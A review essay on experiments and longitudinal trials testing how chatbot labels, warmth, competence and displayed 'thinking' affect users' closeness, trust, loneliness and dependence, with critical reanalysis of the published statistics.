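This seems to contradict the 2025 result, in which people with a higher opinion of chatbots were more eager to keep talking. Both results can fit the theory that people judge a chatbot against their expectations, because an assistant that helps with a practical task can fail more visibly than the scripted chatbot used in 2025. But the operators performed at a human level, so the assistant that disappointed users was not incompetent. Raising users' expectations may therefore do harm even when the failures are minor.

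The two beliefs also differ in scope. Ana believes that chatbots *can* be intelligent, which doesn't imply that the one she is using is. She can be pleased when it does well and decide it is one of the weaker ones when it doesn't. A metaphor that likens this particular assistant to an expert leads people to expect a standard that it has to meet within minutes. So the 2025 finding is not a good reason for companies to advertise a chatbot as brilliant, even if belief in chatbot intelligence does make people enjoy chatbots more.

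### Is it a person or an AI?

Many researchers have tested the effect of a simpler piece of information, whether the partner is labeled a human or an AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 German university students. Each student exchanged answers to questions with a partner of the same gender. The personal questions covered topics such as their most treasured memory and what they valued in a friendship.

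Instead of using a live partner, the researchers used answers they had collected in advance, some from real students and some from a Google language model that they had asked to play six fictional students. This let them show the same answers under either label. They measured closeness with a version of the overlapping circles that had nine pictures instead of seven.

After the personal questions, students who thought they were talking to a human averaged 4.17 for closeness, compared with 3.72 for those who thought they were talking to an AI (p = 0.028). The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one student from each group at random, the one who thought their partner was an AI would feel closer more than 40% of the time.

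Closeness grew during the conversation under both labels, by 1.03 points under the AI label and 1.21 under the human label. By subtraction, more than half of the label's effect on final closeness was already present before the personal questions began, when partners had exchanged only their names, ages, towns and subjects of study.

Students also wrote less to a supposed AI, about 182 words compared with 198, and those who wrote more tended to feel closer. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people felt less close because they were less motivated to engage. But even if writing more does make people feel closer, the difference in length would account for only roughly a quarter of the gap in closeness, because length and closeness were only modestly correlated (0.26).

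In the 2025 experiment, people who believed chatbots are intelligent wrote less and felt closer to the chatbot. If they had written less because they were unmotivated, as may have happened in Germany, they would probably have felt less close. It is therefore somewhat more likely that they wrote less for another reason, such as confidence that the chatbot would understand them.

### An experiment in which the label made no difference

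In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025) found no such effect. Their 307 German and Canadian participants answered ten personal questions in writing, believing they were testing a matchmaking service. The researchers then told them they had been matched with a human or an AI, and showed them the match's answers to the same questions. These answers were the same under both labels, and ChatGPT had written all of them.

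The label had no significant effect on closeness (p = 0.74) or on interest in love, friendship or sex with the match (p = 0.78). People did notice the label, since they rated the AI's answers as less natural, less humanlike and less conscious. Closeness depended mostly on how much they liked the answers. The journal version, *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (2026), reports the same result.

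Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

- **Effort.** Participants in the matchmaking study had finished writing before they learned who their match was, so the label could not make them write less. In the German study it could.
- **A live partner.** The German students thought someone was reading their answers and replying. The matchmaking participants read a finished profile, much as they would on a dating site. This can't be the whole reason, since much of the German gap was there before the main conversation started.
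- **The statistics.** Szczuka and colleagues compared the groups after allowing for how much people liked the answers. If an AI label makes people like the answers less, and therefore feel less close, this adjustment removes the very effect that the researchers were looking for.
- **Chance.** Without that adjustment, a study with 307 people would miss an effect as large as the German one about four times in ten, by a rough calculation.

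The matchmaking researchers also excluded 192 people who could not correctly say whether their match was human or AI. This probably did not hide an effect of the label. The exclusions would have removed people in the AI group who found the answers too human to be a machine's, and people in the human group who found them too mechanical. Losing both should, if anything, have made the label's effect look larger.

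Both studies are consistent with a small, real effect that appears more clearly when people believe that someone is there and can decide how much effort to make.

### Why "human" means more than "intelligent"

Even if labeling a chat partner "human" reliably changed how people responded, this would be weak evidence about belief in intelligence, because the label changes many other beliefs too. Students who are told their partner is human also believe that the partner has feelings and a body, might judge them, and is giving up part of the evening to talk. People who disagree about a chatbot's intelligence can agree that it is a machine and differ about what it can do.

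People told that their partner is human also learn that what the partner tells them is probably true. In the German experiment, a language model playing a student described a most treasured memory. A student who thought the partner was human could take this as a confidence, but one who thought it was an AI would assume the memory was invented and might well feel less close to the partner for that reason alone, however intelligent the AI seemed.

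Describing a chatbot as human does not always make people like it more. Xu and colleagues told a fifth group that Neo was a friend whom Casey had met in a chatroom. This group credited Neo with more intentions and opinions than any other group did, but rated it lowest for social intelligence and liked it least. In one of the conversations, Neo hints that it is always close to Casey and perceives what Casey perceives. This remark can pass as a glitch when it comes from a chatbot, but it is alarming from a person met online. Participants in the fifth group had higher standards for how a friend should behave, and Neo did not meet them.

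A label can affect people even when they doubt it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as Chatbot D12 and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and rated Sam as more able to think and feel, although most of them suspected that both were chatbots. They did not trust Sam significantly more, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

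The study had only 22 participants, so its exact results may not hold up. Each participant also met both chatbots, so they could easily notice that the introductions differed and guess what the researchers expected. But if people open up more to a chatbot introduced as human even when they take it to be a machine, the introduction must affect them partly through something other than their beliefs. A name and a job may be enough to trigger the habits of ordinary conversation, which is how Nass and Moon would have explained the effect.

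## Experiments that change how the chatbot behaves

Telling people that a chatbot has a mind, or that it is a person, only modestly changes how close they feel to it. The chatbot's behaviour may matter more. If a capable chatbot makes people feel close to it whatever they believed beforehand, Ana's high opinion of chatbots may just reflect the good ones she has used. Ability may hardly matter, though, if people feel close to a chatbot because it is friendly.

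Researchers can change a chatbot's behaviour with a prompt, written instructions that the language model receives before the user types anything. With different prompts, the same model can give curt or friendly answers, and good or poor ones, in a single experiment.

### Nine versions of one chatbot

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 115 people with an average age of 21. Each participant talked to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0 about one assigned topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice. All the participants knew it was an AI.

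For 58 participants, the researchers set the chatbot's competence and warmth each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, which made nine versions. The prompt linked competence to intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence, and warmth to friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness and sincerity. Each participant interacted with each version twice and rated it after the second interaction. The other 57 participants interacted with nine versions that differed in two kinds of empathy.

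The table shows how much higher or lower participants rated the medium and maximal versions than the minimal ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Medium competence | Maximal competence | Medium warmth | Maximal warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +2.56 | +3.02 | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Trust | +1.97 | +2.31 | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| Frustration | −1.95 | −2.16 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Similarity to oneself | +0.71 | +0.77 | +0.84 | +1.03 |
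| Closeness | +0.51 | +0.41 | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| Human-likeness | no significant effect | no significant effect | +1.02 | +1.31 |

Competence affected usefulness, trust and frustration far more than warmth did. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence did not. Both increased closeness, which participants rated with the overlapping circles. At the maximal level, warmth increased closeness nearly twice as much as competence did, and this difference is probably not due to chance. The two effects were almost equal at the medium level.

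A more capable chatbot therefore makes people feel somewhat closer to it. This strengthens one rival explanation of the 2025 finding, that earlier good experiences produced both the belief and the feelings. The competence prompt raised both people's opinion of the chatbot's ability and their closeness to it, as a confounder would.

The effect on closeness is small, though, given how much the chatbot's ability changed. Participants rated the maximal versions 2.97 points more competent than the minimal ones and felt 0.41 points closer to them, or about 0.14 points of closeness for each point of competence. In the 2025 experiment, each point of belief in chatbots' intelligence was associated with 0.32 points of closeness. The comparison is rough because believing that chatbots in general are intelligent differs from rating one chatbot as competent, and these participants barely got to know each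 version. But it suggests that finding a chatbot capable only partly explains the 2025 link.

### Closer but no more human

The competence prompt made people feel closer to the chatbot but had no detectable effect on how human it seemed (p = 0.23). This suggests that ability can make people feel closer to a chatbot without making it seem more human.

A small sample is unlikely to explain why competence had no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. If warmth increased closeness only by making the chatbot seem more human, each point of human-likeness would add 0.76 / 1.31 = 0.58 points of closeness. Competence would then have had to add about 0.7 points of human-likeness to increase closeness by 0.41 points in the same way. The published test result implies that it added no more than about 0.25. If warmth also increased closeness in other ways, each point of human-likeness would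 add less closeness, and competence would have needed to add even more human-likeness.

This is good evidence that ability does not work only by making a chatbot seem human, but it does not rule out anthropomorphism in a broader sense. A single question measured human-likeness, and some people may have thought it was about the chatbot's writing style. Participants also felt that the more competent versions shared their feelings slightly more (by 0.45 points), and attributing emotions to a machine is also a form of anthropomorphism.

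### One instruction, several impressions

Changing one part of a chatbot's behaviour affects many of people's impressions of it. Kadambi and colleagues asked participants how warm and competent each version of the chatbot was, how far it shared their feelings, and how well it could take their perspective or understand their intent. The table shows how much each rating changed between the minimal and maximal level of each instruction. "Affective empathy" means sharing the user's feelings, and "cognitive empathy" means working out what the user thinks and feels.

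| Instruction | Rated warmth | Rated competence | Shares my feelings | Understands me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +1.68 | +1.33 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | +0.45 | +1.02 |
| Affective empathy | +1.31 | no clear change | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.32 | +0.80 | no clear change | +0.31 |

People rated the more competent chatbot 0.86 points warmer, perhaps because useful answers seem considerate. This extra warmth could account for more than half of competence's 0.41-point effect on closeness. The warmth instruction raised rated warmth by 2.83 points and closeness by 0.76 points. At that rate, a 0.86-point increase in rated warmth would add 0.23 points of closeness.

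Feeling understood may also explain the closeness, since the competence instruction raised that rating by one point. This fits the theory that people feel close to a chatbot they think can grasp what they mean. The experiment shows that the instruction caused the closeness, but not whether warmth, understanding or something else was the step in between, because researchers can't assign people an impression of the chatbot the way they can assign a prompt.

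The cognitive empathy instruction raised perceived competence (by 0.80 points) more than perceived understanding (0.31), and the affective instruction made the chatbot seem more understanding than the cognitive one did. The cognitive instruction was in effect a second, milder test of competence. It also raised trust (by 0.50 points), human-likeness (0.37) and closeness (0.24). The affective instruction raised closeness by about the same amount (0.27) but didn't affect trust or usefulness.

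In this experiment, trust may explain why competence made people feel closer, but it is a poor general explanation of closeness. If competence increased closeness entirely through trust, each point of trust added about 0.18 points of closeness. Warmth raised trust by 0.60 points, so trust would explain only about a seventh of warmth's effect on closeness.

Researchers disagree about whether warmth or competence has more influence on trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did, the reverse of what Kadambi and colleagues found. Their prompts changed rated warmth and rated competence by similar amounts, so a stronger manipulation of competence doesn't explain their result. The findings may differ because people understand questions about trust differently depending on the situation. Most people asked "To what extent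 do you trust this AI?" after a poor answer about biology probably think of the answer, while someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot might think of its intentions.

### Where more ability stops helping

Nearly all the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. People felt no closer to the most competent versions than to the moderately competent ones, and only 0.16 points closer to the warmest versions than to the moderately warm ones.

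The prompts explain part of this levelling off for competence. Participants rated the medium versions 2.47 points more competent than the minimal ones, but the maximal versions only 0.50 points more competent than the medium ones. Trust rose roughly in proportion, by 1.97 points and then 0.34, so people still responded to the extra ability they noticed. Rated warmth rose more evenly, by 1.75 points and then 1.08, which makes the levelling off in closeness more convincing, because people noticed the extra friendliness of the maximal versions but did not feel much closer to them.

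The effect of competence may mostly show that a bad chatbot puts people off. The published prompt defines competence but does not specify how a minimally competent chatbot should answer, and participants found those versions about two points more frustrating. Each participant also used all nine versions, so they could compare the poor ones with the good ones. Current chatbots rarely answer questions about history or exercise very badly, so improving them further might make little difference to how close people feel to them. Ana and Ben would probably both expect a usable answer, so the difference between their beliefs is unlike the difference between a minimal and a medium version.

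Kadambi and colleagues also say that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human. Their results provide little support for this claim, because the effect of warmth on human-likeness did not depend significantly on competence (p = 0.15).

### Showing the chatbot's "thinking"

A chatbot can also show signs of ability without giving better answers. Many chatbots now display text about their "thinking" before they reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox and colleagues varied this text for 234 Americans who each described two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings.

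One group saw thinking text about expertise, which said the chatbot aimed to rely on evidence and reliable knowledge. Another saw thinking text about emotional support, which said it aimed to validate the user's feelings. In both groups, the text stayed on the screen for five seconds before the advice appeared. A third group got the advice without any thinking text. GPT-4o wrote the advice for all three groups from the same prompt, so the advice should not have differed in quality.

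An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no thinking.

| Rating | No thinking | Expertise | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 71.6* | 65.4 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 39.2 | 49.1* |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.22 | 4.71* |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.58 | 5.29 |
| Desire to continue (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.24 | 4.36 |

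Three of the four questions behind "understanding and trust" asked whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so people felt better understood by a chatbot that had only announced its expertise. Ana's belief that chatbots are intelligent could likewise lead her to read more understanding into an ordinary reply.

However, the expertise text did not significantly raise rated competence, so a higher opinion of the chatbot's ability may not be the reason. Another possible reason is the five-second wait, which only the groups that saw thinking text had. Several participants took the pause as a sign of effort. One said that the chatbot "was really processing before responding", which gave them confidence.

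Neither kind of text significantly increased desire to continue, measured here as wanting to talk to the chatbot again about the same kind of problem. Both groups averaged about half a point higher than the group without thinking text, but differences this large would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10). With no more than 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of half a point. Each conversation was also only one message and one reply, which gave people little reason to want more.

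Both texts raised expectations that the advice did not always meet. One participant said the expertise text seemed to promise a strategic, personal answer, which made the basic reply more disappointing. Others found the expert chatbot cold. One thought it competent and logical but "wouldn't necessarily want to discuss my feelings with it". These comments fit the theory that high expectations help only until the chatbot obviously fails, and they show why people impressed by a chatbot's ability may still not feel close to it.

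### An avatar that looks clever

*Effect of anthropomorphism and perceived intelligence in chatbot avatars of visual design* (Ma, Khynevych and colleagues, 2025) adds very little, despite its promising title. The experiment was designed to vary human-likeness and perceived intelligence separately. Its 160 participants watched 30-second videos of conversations with four chatbots and rated each one. Only the design of the avatar, the picture representing the chatbot, was meant to make it look more or less intelligent.

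Participants rated the "high intelligence" avatars only slightly more intelligent than the "low intelligence" ones, at 80.3 versus 76.8, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Perceived intelligence had a tiny effect on how people rated the experience and no significant effect on empathy or trust.

The paper is also inconsistent. In its analysis of variance, more humanlike avatars improved the experience, but in its path model their total effect was negative. The path coefficients for empathy and trust in the abstract do not match those in the results. The paper gives a reliability score for a one-question measure of intelligence, although that kind of score needs at least two questions. The numbers of men and women in the text are swapped in the table. Even without these errors, the experiment would show how people react to a picture rather than to an intelligent chatbot.

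### Warm replies and feeling understood

Changing only how a chatbot talks can make people feel closer to it. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) had 163 people chat freely with one of three versions of a chatbot. The "relational" version was warm and empathetic, the "non-relational" one was factual and avoided emotional language, and the third used the model's default style. People who talked to the relational version felt closer to it and found it more humanlike and empathetic than the other groups did.

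The chats lasted eight minutes, according to *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026). People also thought the warm version was more able to experience emotions. The default style did about as well as the factual one. All three versions ran on the same kind of language model, so people don't need a cleverer chatbot to feel closer to it. Warm replies may still have made the chatbot seem cleverer, as they did slightly in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues.

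In a second experiment, with 158 people, Telari and colleagues also varied the chatbot's questions. Some participants got small talk and others got personal questions adapted from an exercise that helps strangers become close. The personal questions led people to say more about themselves. People who said more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it, but the questions did not increase closeness directly. Warm replies again increased closeness, and they affected it more than the depth of the questions did.

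The responsiveness theory of intimacy predicts this sequence. But the researchers assigned only the questions and the style of reply. They measured how much people disclosed and how responsive they found the chatbot, so the order of the steps is partly an assumption. People who already feel close to a chatbot may well disclose more and see more understanding in its replies. The sequence also doesn't fully fit the 2025 finding, in which people who believed chatbots are intelligent felt closer even though they wrote less.

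In the group whose chatbots varied in warmth and competence, Kadambi and colleagues found that people who discussed relationships or lifestyle averaged 2.51 for closeness, compared with 1.68 for those who discussed history or biology. This gap of 0.83 points is slightly larger than the effect of maximal warmth and twice that of maximal competence. Topic made no significant difference to trust or usefulness. People who talk to a chatbot about relationships will therefore probably feel closer to it than people who talk to it about biology, even if both think it equally intelligent.

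### A friendly chatbot and a candid one

Designers could make a chatbot less warm to keep users from misunderstanding what it is. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared a "relational" style with a "transparent" one that reminded the user that an AI has no feelings. They showed two short written conversations to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The relational chatbot says that it cares, that it is proud of the student and that "I've got your back no matter what happens". The transparent one says that many students feel this way and that research supports sharing feelings clearly.

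On a scale from 1 to 5, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher than the transparent one for closeness (3.62 against 2.83), human-likeness (4.03 against 3.30), liking (4.39 against 3.78) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). Of those who chose a style or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Among parents, the figures were 53% and 29%.

Adolescents very likely found the friendly, relational chatbot more helpful than the transparent one, even though both gave similar advice. Their average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 for the relational style and 3.88 for the transparent one, a larger gap than the one for trust. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, because the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). By a rough calculation from the published spreads, however, a direct comparison of the averages would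 be clearly significant. The high p value probably comes from how the statistical model adjusted for other characteristics of the adolescents. If warmth did make the chatbot seem more useful, researchers who surveyed people afterwards could easily mistake that opinion for the cause of the closeness.

The transparent script was cooler in tone and also denied that AI has feelings, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of believing that denial. The adolescents were also reading about another student's conversation with the chatbot, and may have rated how close those two seemed.

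Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had somewhat poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10). They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress. This fits the idea that people who lack company are drawn to chatbots. But Kim and colleagues did not ask how intelligent the adolescents thought chatbots were, so their results cannot show whether loneliness explains part of the 2025 link.

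### Changing belief and behaviour together

In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a chat partner who gave supportive or less supportive replies. The experiment also varied whether people believed the partner was a human or a chatbot. The replies affected how people felt afterwards, but what they believed about the partner did not.

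In the German experiment with students, however, Kleinert and colleagues found that a language model's answers could create more closeness than real students' answers did, but only when participants thought a human had written them. The experiments also used different tasks. Supportive replies to good news may be pleasant whoever writes them, while a personal memory has to seem real.

Both experiments varied whether the partner seemed human, not how intelligent it seemed. To test the effect of perceived intelligence, researchers could describe a chatbot as either highly intelligent or fairly limited, then give people either a capable version or a mediocre one. If believing a chatbot is intelligent is enough to make people feel closer to it, those who heard the favorable description should feel closer to both versions. If Ana's opinion only reflects good experiences, the description should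 make no difference, and people should feel closer to the capable version. If people judge chatbots against their expectations, the favorable description should make them feel closer to the capable version and less close to the mediocre one.

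## Studies over weeks and records of everyday use

Someone who enjoys four minutes with a chatbot may be bored with it a week later, or may have begun to miss it. Several teams have followed people for days or weeks, mostly to learn whether chatbots make them lonely or dependent. They rarely asked beforehand how intelligent people thought chatbots were, so there is little evidence, most of it indirect, on whether that belief leads to lasting closeness.

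### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They checked screenshots to confirm that people did so. Of the 183, 155 finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games.

On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or to social health, a score based on 18 questions about friendships, family and belonging. Chatbot users also didn't think the chatbot had affected their relationships any more than game players thought the games had. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small effect, but a large one in either direction is unlikely.

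The chatbot users did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to. After one week, they averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but no longer significant after three. If anything, talking to Replika made people want company more for a short time.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked 65 people from each group whether they had continued the activity. Forty had kept playing the word games, but only 14 had kept talking to Replika, and six of those were still doing so. In the 2025 experiment by Cox and colleagues, people rated their wish to continue at nearly 5 out of 7 after a few minutes with a scripted chatbot. The two studies used different chatbots, but such a rating evidently does little to predict what people will be doing two months later.

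### Who saw a person in the chatbot

On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about Replika's mind and human likeness, and Guingrich and Graziano averaged the answers into one anthropomorphism score. People who wanted company more on day 1 later gave Replika higher scores (a correlation of 0.40). Wanting company had no such link with how people saw the word games.

Loneliness on day 1 did not predict anthropomorphism (0.03). This counts somewhat against the idea that loneliness makes people both think highly of chatbots and feel warmly towards them. The researchers suggest that anthropomorphism depends more on the motivation to connect, which some lonely people have lost.

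Of these longer studies, the trial comes closest to testing belief in intelligence. On day 1, before anyone received a task, participants said how far they believed AI has agency, the researchers' term for the capacity to think. Those who believed it more later anthropomorphised Replika more. The link remained when the statistical models also included general attitudes to AI, so enthusiasm for the technology does not seem to explain all of it. Belief that AI can feel showed no such pattern. It had a negative coefficient in one model and dropped out of the other.

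This result is tentative. The researchers tried 29 possible predictors on only 78 people, and they had not planned this part of the analysis in detail. Five of the 22 anthropomorphism questions also concern the capacity to think, so someone who believes that AI can plan will naturally agree later that Replika can plan. The result fits the idea that believing in a machine's intelligence leads people to see it as more of a person. But because the outcome was anthropomorphism, not closeness, it doesn't show that they then grow fonder of the machine.

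### What the mediation analysis can and cannot show

Guingrich and Graziano think that people who want company see the chatbot as more like a person, and that their conversations with it then affect how they deal with other people. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a middle step and a part that does not.

The final outcome was the size of the social effect that people reported. Participants rated how harmful or helpful Replika had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, and the researchers counted how far each answer was from neutral. The analysis gave these figures:

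- wish to connect → anthropomorphism: 0.54
- anthropomorphism → size of social effect, among people with an equal wish to connect: 0.30
- the route through anthropomorphism: 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16
- the rest of the link between the wish to connect and the social effect: 0.13

The total link is 0.29, and anthropomorphism accounts for a little over half of it. The true size of that part could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.33.

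This calculation assumes that people saw Replika as humanlike before it had a social effect on them. But participants rated both in the same surveys, so the effect could have come first. If Ana practises a difficult conversation with Replika and the real one with her sister goes well, she may then start to think of Replika as more of a person. As with the path model of students' chatbot use, a version with the two steps swapped would fit the data just as well. Random assignment doesn't settle the order, because it determined who talked to Replika but not who wanted company or who saw a person in it.

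A third factor could also raise both ratings, and the word-game players' answers suggest that one did. Players who thought the games had a little bit of a mind also reported larger effects on their social lives, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to change anyone's friendships, so part of this link probably comes from how people fill in questionnaires.

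By day 21, people who anthropomorphised Replika more were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.16 for the games). But anthropomorphism had no significant link with the 18-question social health score, which was based on people's answers about the relationships themselves.

### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled finished. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

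The researchers measured emotional dependence with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". Most people disagreed, and the average after the first week was 1.45 out of 5.

At the end, participants rated their trust in ChatGPT and several other impressions of it. People who trusted it more were more emotionally dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.13). Seeing it as a friend and thinking it shared their emotions were also linked to greater dependence, but less strongly (0.04 each). Those who saw it as a friend also socialised slightly less with other people. But those who thought it showed concern for their feelings socialised slightly more, so seeing the chatbot as more humanlike did not always go with a worse outcome.

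These results don't show how much people trusted ChatGPT beforehand, and someone who has come to rely on it for comfort will probably say by the end that they trust it, whatever they thought at the start. Fang and colleagues also measured cognitive and affective trust with separate questions but report a single result for trust, so it is unclear whether dependence is associated with confidence in ChatGPT's ability or with feeling cared for.

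They did measure perceived intelligence, by asking people to place ChatGPT between pairs of words such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent", but they don't list it among the significant links. This is some evidence that finding a chatbot clever does not by itself make people dependent on it. It is weaker evidence about closeness, which is different from dependence. The analysis also adjusted for how dependent people already were after the first week, so it would have missed any effect of perceived intelligence that appeared within days.

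People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month slightly lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.11 points more dependence on a five-point scale.

The published analysis also found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, but this is doubtful. The standard errors and degrees of freedom (4,896 for 981 people) suggest that the researchers counted each participant five times. Correcting for this makes the standard errors about 2.2 times larger. The links with time spent remain significant, but the benefit of voice for loneliness does not. Of the differences in dependence, only the one between the engaging voice and text remains significant. In a second analysis, which allowed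 for repeated answers from the same people, neither voice differed significantly from text on any outcome.

### Ability and closeness over repeated chats

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked more directly about chatbots' capacity to think. They surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. The three things most strongly associated with the chatbot's psychological impact were perceived agency, how engaged people were and how far they felt the chatbot was aware of them. Psychological impact covered the intensity of the relationship, attachment and signs of dependence, such as missing the chatbot when it was unavailable.

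People who think a companion chatbot is more capable of thought do seem to have stronger relationships with it. But this finding is about the ability people perceive in a particular chatbot, and the researchers did not change that perception experimentally. People may credit a companion with more thought because they have grown attached to it.

In *Tailored to you* (September 2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. They tracked daily how capable people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

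Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, and perceived competence by 0.14. Personalisation made no difference to either, even though people clearly noticed it, so talking to the chatbot again evidently mattered more than being known by it.

Perceived competence and closeness can rise together over five days without being connected. A better test is whether people who find the chatbot unusually competent on Tuesday feel closer to it on Wednesday, allowing for how close they felt on Tuesday, and whether the reverse is also true. Akbulut and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for closeness and the sharing of personal information. It would work equally well for competence and closeness, and it needs daily ratings like theirs.

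The growth in closeness may not last. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people talked to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, seven times over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was far less capable than current models, so people may have run out of things to do with it. But the sense of connection also faded in a month-long British trial with a language model.

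### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In that trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of a Meta language model. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user. The researchers call the friendlier versions "relationship-seeking".

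The researchers wanted to distinguish liking from wanting. People usually want what they like, but a smoker may crave cigarettes while enjoying them less and less. In the 2025 experiment, enjoyment and desire to continue went together after people had used the chatbot for a few minutes, but over a month one can change without the other.

In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired a little of the friendly versions and come to like the cold ones more. The moderately friendly version was the most popular throughout, and the friendliest put some people off.

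The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. The friendly versions caused about 6 points more sadness than the cold ones, and the gap widened over the month. They also made people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But the feeling of being connected to the chatbot and understood by it declined in all groups, and faster with the friendly versions.

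Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own ratings had changed.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers worry about the 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, but this figure doesn't show that they are all becoming dependent. Ratings vary from week to week, so some people would show this pattern by chance, and a tiny rise in wanting with a tiny fall in liking is enough to count. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For friendly versions used for emotional conversations, it was about one more for every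 11.

At the end, participants could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). But people who used the coldest version also often said goodbye, so the friendly versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes overall.

The trial measured how helpful people found the chatbots, which is close to perceived ability, but not whether people believed the chatbots were intelligent. People found the friendly versions no more helpful than the cold ones (a difference of 0.2 points) but missed them more, so a higher opinion of their usefulness does not explain the attachment. This fits the shorter experiments in which warmth increased closeness more than competence did.

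A month with a friendly chatbot didn't make people any better or worse off than a month with a cold one. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference in social health was 0.04. Mood improved slightly more after each conversation with a friendly chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. These comparisons are between kinds of chatbot, so they don't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. Guingrich and Graziano compared chatbot use with word games, which comes closer to answering that, and they also found no average effect.

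### Beliefs that come from using chatbots

Kirk and colleagues also measured beliefs about consciousness, as an outcome of using the chatbot. After a month, AI in general seemed more conscious to people who had used the friendly versions than to those who had used the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. They were also more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, by about 5 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief.

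This makes it more plausible that Ana's good opinion of chatbots came from ones she had already used. But the trial was about the belief that chatbots have feelings, and nobody has shown the same over weeks for the belief that they are intelligent. That belief should be at least as easy to change, since people can see a chatbot's abilities for themselves.

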